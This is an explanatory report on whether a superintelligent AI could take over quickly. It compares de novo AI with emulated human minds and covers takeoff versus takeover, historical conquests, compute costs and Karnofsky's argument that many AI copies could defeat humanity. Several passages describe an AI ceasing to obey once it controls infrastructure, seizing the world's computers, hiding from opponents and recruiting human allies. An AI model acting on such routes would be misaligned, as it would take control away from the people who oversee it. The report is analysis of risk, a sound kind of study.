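# Could a superintelligent AI take over quickly? De novo AI compared with emulated human minds

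## Takeover, speed and the two kinds of digital mind

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which an artificial system gains control over the world's main resources and decisions, and nobody else can reverse it. Discussions of takeover usually concern a superintelligence, a mind or system that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every domain. Much of the disagreement is about whether a superintelligence would need days, months, a few years, or far longer to take over.

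This debate involves two kinds of digital mind. De novo AI, which includes all of today's AI systems, is software that engineers build and train without copying any particular brain. An emulated mind (an "emulation" or "em") would be software that reproduces the working of one particular scanned human brain, but nobody has made one. Emulations serve as a thought experiment because a person running as software would share some of an AI's advantages, such as speed and easy copying, while keeping an ordinary human intellect.

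### Superintelligence and its three forms

Superintelligence is usually defined as any mind that far surpasses human thinking "in virtually all domains of interest". Katja Grace gives this definition, which comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, part of an online reading group she ran on the book that year. The breadth matters because computers have long outdone people at multiplication, and IBM's Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but these narrow victories left humans in control of the planet, as Barrett and Baum (2016) point out in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*.

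Bostrom distinguishes three ways in which a mind could be super, which Grace summarises in *Superintelligence 5*. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. Bostrom's example is an emulation on fast hardware. In a passage that the study notes *From HLAI to Superintelligence* reproduce, he imagines one running at ten thousand times the speed of a biological brain, which could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. The arithmetic is simple. Calendar time is time as the outside world measures it, subjective time is time as the sped-up mind lives through it, and the speedup is the ratio between them:

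subjective time = speedup × calendar time

At a speedup of 10,000, an emulation experiences four hours as 40,000 hours, or about four and a half years without a break, which is plenty of time to write a thesis. At a speedup of a million, an eight-hour day lasts roughly 900 subjective years. Waits lengthen by the same factor, so at a speedup of 10,000 an emulation would wait 27 subjective years for a part that takes one day to arrive.

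A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance far exceeds that of any existing group. Companies are the nearest existing example, though AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* notes that Bostrom reserves the term for systems much more powerful than present human organisations. A hundred million copies of one gifted engineer, all working on parts of the same project and sharing their results, might qualify. Collectives do best on work that divides into pieces. They help less with looking up a fact on the internet, which is Grace's example. A person sped up tenfold finds the fact ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side find it only a little sooner than one would. Organisations can also be slower than their members. A shop assistant can stop a thief at once, but the company may have spent months or years working out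 the procedures that put the assistant there.

Unlike an ordinary company, a group of related copies could be a superorganism, somewhat like an ant colony, whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims.

A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot, however many of them try and however long they take. Its intellectual advantage over us would be roughly like ours over chimpanzees. A chimpanzee would not understand a legal contract even after studying it for a thousand years, and neither would a thousand chimpanzees.

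Bostrom says that the three forms of superintelligence differ in their "direct reach", the tasks each can do immediately, but share an "indirect reach", because any one of them could eventually build the others. A fast enough emulation might design a mind of higher quality than its own after enough subjective centuries, but until then it would still have a human mind, with much more time to think.

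### How an emulation would be made

Sandberg and Bostrom's technical report *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), still the starting point for later work on the subject, sets out a plan for emulating a human mind. Researchers would record the structure of one person's brain in enough detail that a computer model built from the record would think and act much as that person does. Barrett and Baum split the work into scanning, translation and simulation.

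Scanning captures the brain's physical structure. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), laboratories now fix the dead brain chemically, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each section with an electron microscope, which can resolve single synapses (the junctions between neurons). The process destroys the brain and reveals little about how each connection behaves, because electron microscopes detect few of the molecules that a synapse's strength depends on. Researchers therefore also want recordings of the neurons firing, which they have to make while the animal is alive.

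Translation turns the images into a model. Software produces a wiring diagram by lining up the sections and tracing each neuron from one to the next, and people correct its mistakes. The researchers must then give every neuron and synapse the numbers that govern its behaviour, and adjust those numbers until the model's activity matches the recordings.

Simulation means running the finished model. At each small time step, a computer calculates every neuron's next state from its current state and the signals reaching it. The model also needs a real or virtual body to take in sights and sounds and to produce speech or movement. The computing power needed to simulate a human depends on how much biological detail matters, which nobody knows. So far researchers have complete wiring diagrams for a roundworm and the adult fruit fly, but not for a human.

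The word "emulation" has a stricter meaning here than "simulation", even though the last step bears that name. Sandberg and Bostrom put the difference in a short piece of mathematics. Suppose a system has a state *x* that changes according to a rule *f*, and gives outputs according to a rule *g*:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

where *I* is the input and *O* the output. A model with rules *F* and *G* of its own simulates the system if, from nearly the same starting state and with the same inputs, it gives nearly the same outputs. It emulates the system only if *F* is the same rule as *f*, apart from a relabelling of the states. So a simulation may arrive at the right answers by any route, and an emulation has to get there by the original's route. Brains are noisy and probably chaotic, so no copy would track its original exactly for long. Sandberg and Bostrom accept a softer standard,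 on which the copy must stay within the range of what the original might have done under the same noise.

Sandberg and Bostrom also hypothesize that, unlike in most engineering, people could build an emulation without understanding how the brain produces intelligence. The builders would need a complete enough list of the brain's parts and connections, and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment.

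### How de novo AI is made

In *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, Eth (2017) uses "de novo" for AI that people build from scratch. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the Brain and AI*, also contrasts such AI with emulation, and expects that it might work directly on higher-level representations instead of computing billions of neural firings. Eth pictured programmers devising the algorithms of intelligence. This has proved only partly right, because engineers design a system's general layout and learning procedure but do not write its skills.

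Those come from training. A modern language model is a network of billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, which start out more or less random. In the first stage, the network receives a stretch of text and predicts the next word or word fragment. An algorithm compares the prediction with what actually came next and shifts every number slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After enough repetitions over a large share of everything people have written, the network can continue almost any text sensibly. In later stages, developers have the model attempt tasks, such as answering questions or writing programs that must pass a test, and adjust the numbers to make successful behaviour more likely.

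Such a model is de novo AI rather than a rough copy of the human mind, even though its training text comes from people. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate this with a language model trained on one person's diary. The model may reproduce the diarist's style and opinions very well. But a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain, and many different mechanisms could produce the same pages. Training settles on whichever mechanism predicts the text. If asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, the model will probably make up something plausible, whereas a true emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. In the terms above, the diary model is a simulation. A commercial language model is even further from being an emulation, since it learns from the writing of millions of people and has no single brain to match.

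"Neuromorphic" AI falls between the two kinds because it borrows certain features of the brain's architecture without copying anyone's brain. Eth treats it as a third category, while Barrett and Baum classify it as AI of novel design. This report follows Barrett and Baum and counts software as de novo if it does not reproduce a particular person's brain, however brain-like its parts.

### Takeover and decisive strategic advantage

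Bostrom defines a "decisive strategic advantage" as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination" (as given in Katja Grace, *Superintelligence 7*, 2014). If the holder then becomes the world's single decision-making agency, strong enough to solve all major global coordination problems, Bostrom calls the result a singleton.

An actor can hold a decisive strategic advantage without taking over. Readers commenting on Grace's post discussed whether the United States had such an advantage just after the Second World War, when it alone had atomic bombs. One thought that an American attack without moral restraint could have led to world domination. Another answered that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing a large part of its territory and army and most of its manufacturing in 1941 and 1942, and would have survived the loss of a few cities as well.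 The United States did not try to take over the world, so if it did have a decisive strategic advantage, it let the advantage lapse.

Great ability does not guarantee the advantage either. Grace imagines an AI program whose copies can together do far more than all of humanity. If rival companies and governments each control some of the copies, the program has no strategic advantage, because the copies do not act as a single party that could take over.

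The term "takeover" also leaves open what happens afterwards. A benevolent system that governed well would still have taken over if nobody could remove it. Barrett and Baum list catastrophe as a further step, which follows only if the system uses its position to cause one. In their model they assume that human loss of control is not in itself a catastrophe, though they acknowledge that one could contest this.

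### Takeoff and takeover

The word "quickly" can refer to the speed of takeoff, in which AI capability grows from about human level to superintelligence, or the speed of takeover, which is the gaining of control. People arguing about AI often switch between the two meanings. Eth warns readers not to confuse takeoff with takeover, which is easy to do because the names are similar.

Grace reports in *Superintelligence 6* that Bostrom sorts takeoffs by how long they last in calendar time. A fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. The boundaries are evidently loose, since a takeoff of three weeks fits none of these categories. Other writers distinguish "hard" from "soft" takeoffs. Barrett and Baum define a hard takeoff as one that leaves people no opportunity to intervene, and they describe three ways it could happen. The first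 is a hardware overhang, in which the world already has enough computers to run many digital minds as soon as the software exists. The second is that the AI rapidly develops faster hardware for itself. The third is an intelligence explosion, in which an AI improves its own software and each improvement makes it better at producing the next. An intelligence explosion is therefore one possible cause of a short takeoff.

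An AI's takeoff, its climb from human level to superintelligence, can be much faster or slower than its takeover. Suppose an AI system in a laboratory reaches human level on a Friday and is superintelligent by Monday. It runs on one isolated cluster of machines, its owners only let it answer questions, and other people run the factories, power stations and armies. It gains influence only as its owners come to trust its advice, so it takes twenty years to control anything they could not take back. Now suppose instead that the same system's takeoff lasts thirty years. During that time, governments and companies find it useful and put it in charge of freight, electricity, banking and most weapons. It then stops obeying instructions, and within a week it has taken over and nobody can dislodge it.

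The intervals can also overlap. A system might start gathering money, machines and allies well before it was superintelligent, and it might gather enough to take control without ever reaching superintelligence.

Whether an AI could take over quickly depends on the second duration, which starts once a highly capable system exists. The first duration, the takeoff, also matters because a short one gives governments and competitors less time to respond. Grace notes, following Bostrom, that a short takeoff also widens the gap between the leading project and the rest. If capability is growing fast enough, a rival only slightly behind in time may be far weaker when the leader reaches superintelligence.

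## Why no population of emulated humans has taken over

No population of emulated humans has taken over the world because none has ever existed. Nobody has yet emulated a mouse brain, let alone a human one. The absence of such a takeover is therefore not evidence for or against a takeover by AI, and any comparison of AI with emulated humans relies on predictions about how the emulations would behave.

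### How far brain emulation has come

The largest brain with a complete wiring diagram is still a fruit fly's. A map of a male fly's nervous system published in September 2026 covers 166,700 neurons, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026). Researchers have mapped only tiny pieces of mammal brains. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre with about 120,000 neurons, and that people had checked only about 2% of them. The largest mapped piece of human brain is about the same size, less than a millionth of the whole. People had fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells.

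Models built from such maps reproduce only a few of each animal's actions. One of the best worm models simulates 136 of the worm's roughly 300 neurons in detail and steers a virtual body in a zigzag towards a chemical. In 2024 a group at Berkeley fed simulated sugar signals into the taste neurons of a model of the whole fly brain. According to Max Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), the resulting activity resembled recordings from real flies, and the model reproduced a single act of feeding and grooming. The researchers had silenced most of the virtual brain to keep it from interfering. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected a model of 139,255 neurons to a simulated body, which walks, turns and grooms its antennae. The model cannot form memories, because experience cannot change its synapses.

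Simulations with as many neurons as a human brain also exist, but they are much less like a brain than their size suggests. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on about 14,000 graphics processors, the chips that also run most AI. They had no wiring diagram, so they guessed the connections from one author's MRI scan, which was far too coarse to show single cells. They also gave each neuron only a fifth to a tenth as many synapses as a real one has. Schons reports that the model covered about five minutes of brain time at 1/120 of real speed, so the run took about ten hours. Its activity matched brain scans fairly well, but a model can match a coarse scan without containing any of the person's memories or skills.

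Learning is the largest gap. A 2026 memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, distinguishes the rules for how a neuron responds to its inputs over milliseconds, which biologists understand fairly well, from the rules for how synapses strengthen, weaken, appear and vanish over hours and days, which they understand much less well. A human emulation with only the millisecond rules might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not learn, so it could hardly hold down a job or carry out a plan. If the slower rules were present but slightly wrong, the emulation might resemble someone on long-term medication, recognisably the same but with an altered temperament.

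Schons, who led the work on the 2025 report by Zanichelli and colleagues, optimistically estimates that the first human emulation could arrive by the late 2040s and cost tens of billions of dollars, though he adds that it could easily cost ten times as much and take 20 to 50 years longer. He also expects the first emulations to be generic, assembled from data on many brains. If so, they would not be emulated minds in the sense used here. A new Stanford project aims to build a "digital twin" of the human brain, but The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that scientists still have to collect five years of data for it and that its feasibility is in doubt.

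An older model is useful mainly for its structure. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, supposed that emulation needs powerful enough hardware, good enough scanning and enough neuroscience to turn a scan into a working model. It arrives when the last of these does:

arrival date = max(hardware date, scanning date, neuroscience date)

He generated 100,000 random scenarios from his own guesses about each date. Among the scenarios where emulation arrived at all, it came before 2064 in half and before 2040 in only 2.4%. The initial number of emulations depends on which prerequisite arrives last. When hardware comes last, as it did in 56% of the scenarios, a million dollars buys at most one emulation at first. When neuroscience comes last, computers have already become cheaper, and the same million might run hundreds of emulations at once, or billions in the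 more extreme scenarios. This is the hardware overhang described earlier, and it could let a population appear almost overnight.

AI might bring forward the first human emulation. But according to the 2026 memo, the work would probably take a year or more even with superintelligent help, because laboratory-grown neurons need months to mature and a human brain takes months to prepare and scan. If these estimates are roughly right, highly capable de novo AI will exist before any emulated human does, so nobody will be able to learn from a population of emulations first.

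### The argument from comparison

People can still reason about emulations in advance. One argument uses them to show that an AI takeover is unlikely:

- (A) Emulated humans as intelligent as the AI would not seize the world.
- (B) The AI differs from them only in its origin.
- (C) So the AI would not seize the world either.

If a mind's origin alone doesn't affect whether it can take over, (C) follows from (A) and (B). Much of the argument's appeal comes from (A), because an emulated accountant is easy to imagine and seems unlikely to become a dictator.

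The argument depends on what "as intelligent as the AI" means. If the AI is about as intelligent as a person, (A) is plausible, but then (C) is not about superintelligence. If the AI is a quality superintelligence, someone must have altered the emulated humans a great deal to match it, and our sense of how accountants behave is a poor guide to what they would do.

Suppose, then, that the intelligence really is equal and human. Other things still affect the chance of a takeover, which one can write as

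chance of takeover = f(intelligence, speed, number of copies, unity of purpose, knowledge, social position)

(A) is a judgement about one combination of these values, and (B) is the claim that the AI has the same combination. Equal intelligence guarantees a match on only the first of the six values.

Origin also influences the other five, so (B) is hard to satisfy even roughly. The 2026 memo estimates that an emulation would need orders of magnitude more computing power than an AI system doing the same mental work, because the emulation has to reproduce trillions of synapses whether or not the task needs them. The same computers could therefore run far more AI workers, or run them at higher speed. Purpose may differ too, since an emulated person would have private loyalties formed over a lifetime, while an AI would have whatever aims its training produced.

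Emulated humans and language models each have an advantage in knowledge. An emulated surgeon knows medicine and perhaps very little law, while a language model's training text covers both. But the surgeon has spent decades dealing with colleagues, patients and officials, and that experience might be more useful for gaining power than more textbook knowledge.

Social position may vary most. An emulated senator could keep her allies and voters if they accepted her as the same woman. *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes a scenario, set around 2080, in which a company builds an emulation called Emma from scans of thousands of volunteers and treats her as a product. Its staff watch her constantly and erase her memory. They stage escapes to see whether she will copy herself or kill her enemies, and they edit her mind whenever she chooses wrongly. Before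 releasing her, they also test whether groups of her copies will conspire against humanity when given a staged chance. Emma is as intelligent as the senator but has almost none of her opportunities. A de novo AI could be in either position, depending on whether its owners keep it in a test environment or give it the passwords to their systems.

(A) is not safe either. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* describes an uploaded human as cut off from the rest of humanity and potentially very powerful, because she could think fast and modify her own mind, but it still treats her as at least mostly aligned with human values. Bradley and Saad's fictional company tests Emma's copies for conspiracy, so it evidently doubts (A) too.

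Stipulating that the AI matches the emulations in all six respects makes (B) true. (C) then follows from (A), but it applies only to an AI that is as fast, as numerous and as divided as humans, and developers have no reason to keep their systems within those limits.

### Ten thousand engineers on rented computers

(A) is most convincing when the population is well defined and modest. Suppose somebody emulates a gifted engineer, makes 10,000 copies and runs them at human speed on rented computers. Suppose also, generously, that all 10,000 agree to try to take over the world.

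On present estimates, 10,000 emulated engineers could not begin a takeover because the world has too few chips to run them. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that one real-time emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, a standard AI chip made by Nvidia, mainly because the state of every synapse has to fit in the chips' memory. At 20,000 chips each, the engineers would need 200 million. The paper relies on a forecast that the whole world will have the equivalent of about 40 million H100s by the end of 2026, enough for 2,000 emulations if they used every chip. Renting the chips would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour for each engineer, or $200 million to $800 million an hour for all of them.

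Even if better hardware made the rent affordable, the engineers would still do too little thinking to take over. In a calendar month they complete 10,000 engineer-months of work. If they worked all 168 hours of the week, which might be possible if they returned to a rested state instead of sleeping, they would do the work of about 42,000 people working 40 hours each, the engineering staff of a very large company. The people who would resist them, in governments, armies, police forces and other companies, number in the millions and are on average not much less clever.

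The engineers also depend on whoever owns the computers. The owner can stop them all by cutting the power, and will probably do so if they miss a payment. Moving elsewhere would be slow and conspicuous. According to the memo, the state of one emulation takes up three to five petabytes. Transferring four petabytes at ten gigabits a second would take about 37 days, and the copy would then need thousands more chips at the destination, whose owner would have to not object.

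The engineers need other people to do physical work. They can sell software and use the proceeds to hire staff or order machinery, but suppliers deliver at the usual pace, and any employee who works out the project's purpose can tell the police. The engineers could still do real damage by breaking into computer systems or, once their firm was rich, buying influence. Over decades the firm might become one of the most powerful in the world, but governments could still tax it, break it up or shut it down.

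None of these obstacles comes from the engineers being emulated humans. Ten thousand de novo AI systems with the same ability and speed, housed in premises owned by someone else, would face them too, and to that extent the argument from comparison succeeds. But the obstacles would shrink for either group if it ran a thousand times faster, owned the power station, or advised the general staff of a large army.

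### Billions of minds and no world ruler

The closest evidence about emulated humans comes from living ones. More than eight billion people have the kind of brain an emulation would copy, and nobody in recorded history has ruled the world. Human-level intelligence, even in billions of people, is evidently not enough by itself to take control of the world.

The historical record is good evidence for only a narrow conclusion, because everyone who tried to rule the world faced opponents who were just as intelligent and far more numerous. Much of humanity's thinking also goes into contests between people, such as lawsuits in which each company's lawyers work against the other's, and most of the rest goes into private aims that people pursue separately. History therefore provides little evidence about what a billion equal minds could do if they agreed. Would-be rulers also could not be in two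 places at once, had to rely on deputies with ambitions of their own, and eventually died. Copying would free an emulation from much of this, though perhaps not all. Bradley and Saad suppose that Emma's performance drops sharply if she runs for more than about a hundred subjective years without a reset.

Humans as a species have done better than any individual. Together they control most of the planet's resources, and no other animal can reverse that. In Bradley and Saad's scenario, the few people who worry about emulations cite this precedent and point out that humans threatened the survival of less capable hominids. Whether humans owe their position to intelligence or to accumulated culture is disputed, but either way it took them many thousands of years. The precedent therefore supports the possibility of a takeover much better than it supports a quick one.

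### Small forces that conquered empires

Some conquests were far quicker, though no one has shown that the conquerors were more intelligent than the people they conquered. Daniel Kokotajlo described three of them as possible precedents for an AI takeover in a 2020 post for the research group AI Impacts.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. He talked his way into Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, took the emperor hostage and governed through him. When a Spanish force twice the size of his own came to arrest him, he defeated it and took the survivors into his army. The Aztecs drove him out of the city in 1520, killing many of his men. He then organised a general uprising of peoples who resented Aztec rule. In the final assault of May 1521 he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors.

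Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a civil war and an epidemic. He seized the emperor and ruled through puppets. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers. By 1513 he had carried out a plan from 1506 to seize strategic ports around the Indian Ocean, though his opponents sometimes had more cannons.

Kokotajlo credits these successes to technology that was better, though not overwhelmingly so, and to greater diplomatic and strategic skill. He thinks the skill came from experience, because the Spanish and Portuguese had done this sort of thing before and their victims had never faced it. He infers that an AI would not need godlike technology, or more power than the rest of the world combined, to take over. Nobody has any experience of taking over the world, so his argument relies heavily on the assumption that an AI's superior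 intelligence might substitute for experience.

Readers objected that disease, rather than skill, had defeated the Native Americans, and some cited Jared Diamond's *Guns, Germs, and Steel*. Kokotajlo replied that smallpox reached Tenochtitlan only after the Aztecs had driven Cortés out, that it killed his allies too, and that he still had to fight his way back in against an enormous army. This reply is reasonable for Mexico but weaker for Peru, where the epidemic and the civil war had begun before Pizarro arrived. Disease played no part in Afonso's victories, but his case is the least like a takeover, because he wanted ports and left the inland empires standing. Kokotajlo allowed that if disease mattered more than he thought, the lesson would be that a moderate advantage is enough in times of chaos. After reading several histories, he said in a talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*,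 that his overall opinion had not changed.

The local allies are a more serious difficulty for the idea that a tiny force defeated an empire. Spaniards made up roughly 1% of the army that took Tenochtitlan. Most of the fighting was between Mexicans. Cortés led one side and came out on top afterwards, when the Spanish broke their treaties with the peoples who had helped them. Kokotajlo accepts this and suggests a similar war between people with AI advisers and people without them, in which the side with advisers wins and the advisers end up in charge. On this reading, the conquests are evidence about how a small group can use strength that others have built up, and they depended on the defenders being divided.

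The Spanish conquests were also quick only in a limited sense. Cortés needed about two years to take the Aztec capital, and the Spanish did not fully control the Inca lands until 1572, forty years after Pizarro arrived. Each conquest covered one region, and other powers were too far away to interfere. One reader asked why such takeovers are so rare now, and suggested that leading states might punish anyone who tried.

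Still, the conquests weaken premise (A). The conquistadors were few and had ordinary human minds running at ordinary speed. They differed from their opponents mainly in knowledge, equipment and position, and that was enough to bring down two empires. Emulated humans with a comparable advantage might do the same, so equal intelligence does not make a population harmless. The 10,000 engineers are harmless because they have no such advantage and no divided enemy to exploit.

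### The argument for a quick takeover in four premises

The argument for a quick takeover therefore has to rest on more than high intelligence. It needs four premises about a highly capable system:

1. The system does far more or far better thinking per month than its opponents.
2. The thinking serves one purpose.
3. The system can turn the thinking into physical control in time.
4. No rival stops it.

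In the first premise, "opponents" means the people and machines that would resist. They may be far fewer than all of humanity, since most people would not notice an attempt until late. In the third premise, "in time" means before the opponents can organise a response, so a system that stays hidden has more time than one everybody is watching.

The 10,000 engineers do not satisfy the first, third or fourth premise. Humanity as a whole does an immense amount of thinking but does not satisfy the second. A superintelligence that can only answer questions from an isolated cluster may satisfy the first two but not the third.

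Cortés won without satisfying the first premise, since 500 Spaniards cannot have done more thinking than several million Aztecs. A takeover therefore does not require all four premises. If they all hold, a quick takeover follows, but refuting one removes only this argument for it. A system could still use someone else's army, as Cortés did, or people could give it control of the weapons in advance.

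Because the argument needs all four premises, moderate doubts about each can make it unlikely that all of them hold. Someone who gave each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones held, would give all four together a chance of 0.8⁴, or about 41%. At 50% each, the figure falls to about 6%. These numbers are only illustrative. The assumption that the earlier premises hold matters because a system that thinks far more than its opponents can spend some of that thinking on finding people to do its physical work, or on setting its rivals against each other. Someone who doubts the third and fourth premises when imagining 10,000 engineers might doubt them much less when imagining ten billion.

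## Thinking faster and in more copies

The first premise of the argument for a quick takeover says that the system does far more, or far better, thinking per month than its opponents. "More" is the easier half to test, because one can count it. If N copies of a mind each run at a speedup of k for T calendar years, then

thinking done = N × k × T person-years

Suppose 1,000 emulated people run at 100 times human speed for 90 days. Each lives through 9,000 days, or about 25 years, for a total of about 25,000 person-years. A hundred thousand people at ordinary speed would do the same amount of thinking in those 90 days.

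Whether that is enough depends on the opposition. If M people resist at ordinary speed over the same period, T cancels out, and the copies do more thinking only if N × k exceeds M. The thousand emulations do as much thinking as 100,000 people, so a million officials, soldiers and engineers working against them would still do ten times as much. Any AI systems the opponents use also count toward M.

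The formula treats all person-years as equal, which overstates how much the copies can accomplish. A thousand copies of one engineer share her training and blind spots, so they will probably have fewer different ideas than a thousand engineers from different places.

### The waiting limit

A speedup shortens only the thinking. Let f be the fraction of a plan's duration that consists of waiting for the outside world, such as a delivery, a court's decision or an experiment that nobody can hurry. The waiting stays as it was and the rest shrinks:

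new duration = old duration × (f + (1 − f)/k)

However large the speedup k, the plan still takes at least f times its original duration, where f is the fraction spent waiting, so it can't be shortened by more than a factor of 1/f. A ten-year plan with 20% waiting takes two years and a month at a speedup of 100, and still takes two years at a speedup of a million. Computer engineers call this formula Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a program gains from extra processors.

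Extra copies also can't speed up thinking that has to happen in order because each step uses the result of the one before. Suppose one person's ten-year plan consists of two years of waiting, three years of thinking in order, and five years of thinking that copies could share out.

| Who carries out the plan | Waiting | Thinking in order | Thinking that copies can share | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
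| One person | 2 years | 3 years | 5 years | 10 years |
| 1,000 copies at human speed | 2 years | 3 years | 2 days | 5 years |
| One copy at 100 times human speed | 2 years | 11 days | 18 days | 2 years 1 month |
| 1,000 copies at 100 times human speed | 2 years | 11 days | 26 minutes | 2 years 11 days |

Under this plan, one fast mind does much better than a thousand slow ones, and running a thousand fast minds instead of one saves less than three weeks.

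The limit applies to a particular plan, though, and a mind with subjective decades to spare will look for a plan with less waiting. It might replace some experiments with calculation, place all its orders on the first day, or buy a factory instead of building one. So the formula does not prove that a takeover must take years. But it does mean that, for a given plan, more speed soon makes little difference. If 20% of a ten-year plan is waiting, a tenfold speedup cuts it to 2.8 years, and any further speedup can save only about another ten months.

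### What one mind costs to run

Both N and k depend on how much computing one mind needs. Researchers usually measure this in FLOPS, the number of basic arithmetic operations a computer performs per second. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 report estimated the FLOPS needed for a human emulation at several levels of biological detail. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists the three levels that participants in Sandberg and Bostrom's workshop found most plausible, at 10¹⁸, 10²² and 10²⁵ FLOPS. The lowest figure is for a network of simple neurons that either fire or don't. The middle one is for a model that tracks the electrical state of every small stretch of every neuron, and the highest is for a model that also tracks the concentrations of about a hundred chemicals in each stretch.

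These estimates differ by a factor of ten million, and seventeen years of research have not narrowed the gap much. Zanichelli and colleagues still cite the 2008 report's full range of 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOPS, and they expect no precise figure until researchers agree on how much detail a faithful emulation needs.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates 3 × 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOPS, near the bottom of the range. Its model uses moderately detailed neurons and saves computation by updating a synapse only when a signal reaches it. The simulation takes 10,000 steps a second, but a typical neuron in the cortex fires only one to five times a second, so nearly all the updates would be unnecessary if every synapse were updated at every step. With this saving, memory rather than arithmetic determines how many chips are needed.

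Better chips will help emulations less than the growth in arithmetical speed suggests, because the links between chips are improving more slowly. Zanichelli and colleagues report that peak arithmetical speed has tripled every two years, while the speed of the links has grown only 1.4 times in the same time. Over ten years at those rates, arithmetic becomes about 240 times faster and the links about five times faster.

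The links limit an emulation's speed because every chip has to finish its share of a step and exchange signals with the others before the next step can begin. Each step covers 100 microseconds of brain time, so at human speed the chips have 100 microseconds to complete it. At ten times human speed they have ten microseconds, but the arithmetic alone takes about eleven by the memo's calculation. At a hundred times they have one microsecond, roughly the time a single message takes to cross the network and come back. The memo therefore puts the top speed on present hardware at about five times human speed. Bostrom's emulation at 10,000 times human speed would need computers of a quite different design.

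Up to that ceiling, speeding up an emulation is cheaper than copying it. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* describes the economist Robin Hanson's reasoning that an emulation running twice as fast needs about twice the computing power but about the same memory. If memory is the main expense, the chips that hold one emulation can run it at five times human speed for little extra money, whereas five copies would need five times as many chips.

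On these figures, the thousand emulations in the first example would occupy 20 million H100s, about half the world's AI chips at the end of 2026 according to the memo's forecast. At five times human speed, they would do about 1,200 person-years of thinking in 90 days instead of 25,000, and renting the chips for that period would cost about $86 billion.

De novo AI is far cheaper to run than an emulated mind. According to the memo, one running instance of a leading AI model needs 8 to 16 H100s, so the chips for one emulation could run 1,250 to 2,500 instances instead. If the models of 2028 to 2030 need a hundred chips each, the number falls to about 200. The gap in price is even wider. A model writes a 2,000-word document for a few cents, while an emulated person would need several hours at about $40,000 an hour, or about a million times as much. The emulated person's document might be better,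 but it would have to be far better to justify the extra cost.

### Minds on all the world's computers

In a familiar takeover story, a new superintelligence steals most of the world's computers and uses them to run itself. *What if you turned the world's hardware into AI minds?* (Grace, 2016) estimated how many minds it would gain. Grace put the world's hardware at a couple of hundred exaFLOPS or more (an exaFLOPS is 10¹⁸ FLOPS). Published estimates of the brain's computing power ranged from 3 × 10¹³ to 10²⁵ FLOPS, with a median of 10¹⁸. At the median, all the world's computers could have run a hundred to a thousand human-like minds. At the lowest estimate, they could have run fewer than a hundred million, and at the highest, less than one.

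Grace compared the median result to the staff of a company that spends a few hundred million dollars a year on wages, such as Facebook in 2016. A workforce like that would greatly strengthen one side of a conflict, but it would not outweigh everyone else.

Ten years later, Grace's conclusion still holds for emulations. An H100 performs about 6.7 × 10¹³ ordinary operations a second, so the 40 million H100-equivalents forecast for the end of 2026 would perform about 2.7 × 10²¹. Dividing by her median estimate of the operations per second one mind needs gives 2,700 minds. The memo's estimate, based on memory instead, is 2,000.

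This conclusion doesn't hold for de novo AI. An H100 also has special circuits for multiplying large tables of numbers, which is most of what an AI model does. Brain simulations can't use these circuits. With them, each chip reaches about 10¹⁵ FLOPS, and the world's stock about 4 × 10²². In a 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith gave 10¹⁵ FLOPS as his central estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain's mental work by any method. If that is right, the same chips can do enough arithmetic for 40 million minds of human ability. If each instance needs 8 to 16 chips, they could run only 2.5 to 5 million instances, although each can handle many requests at once.

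The hardware that could run 2,000 emulated humans could run millions of AI workers. Almost all of the difference comes from copying the brain's mechanism, when reproducing its results would be enough. Training a smaller network to imitate an emulation might close the gap. According to the memo, this would probably work for the next few seconds of a person's behaviour, but the imitation probably wouldn't stay faithful over months or years.

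### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, argued in 2022 that AIs no cleverer than humans could defeat all of humanity if there were enough of them.

He started from the fact that training a model takes far more computing than running it. Drawing on a forecast by his colleague Ajeya Cotra, he supposed that developers train the first human-level system around 2036 with 10³⁰ operations, and that one copy needs 10¹⁴ operations a second to run. Then

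10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years

The developer could therefore use the computing power that created the system to run several hundred million copies for a year each. That is more than a hundred times the number of active and reserve personnel in the American armed forces, and equal to 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money, rent more computers and look for ways to run more copies on each computer, until there were billions of copies.

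Karnofsky's argument holds only if the system can do anything a person can do remotely from a computer, and its developer can still use the training computers after training ends. The copies must also cooperate with one another against humans. Karnofsky assumed they would because he was asking only whether they would win if they tried.

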